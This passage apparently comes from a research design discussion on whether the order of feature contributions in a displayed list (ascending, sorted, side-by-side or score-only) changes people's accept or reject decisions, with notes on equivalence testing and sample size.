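If people revise their opinion after every row, as in the belief-adjustment model, the ascending list should produce more rejections in the mixed cases and make no difference in the one-sided ones. The one-sided cases could therefore help show which mechanism is at work.

If order effects are small, decisions should be similar in every group. To support this view, researchers would need an equivalence test like the one Weerts and colleagues used, not just a non-significant result. They would need about 1,710 independent decisions per group to rule out a difference of five percentage points in either direction, assuming order has no effect.

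People who think that other display choices matter more than order would expect the three single lists to produce similar results. They might expect a different result from the side-by-side view, because it changes the layout as well as the order. A fairer test of their view would also vary another feature, such as whether each row has a label like "raises risk". If half of each group saw the labels, researchers could compare the effects of labels and order on the same decisions.

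Finally, if the sorted groups made the same decisions, an extra group that saw only the score would show whether people had ignored the contributions. If the score-only group also made those decisions, people probably weren't using the list. If it decided differently, people were using the contributions, but their order made little difference.
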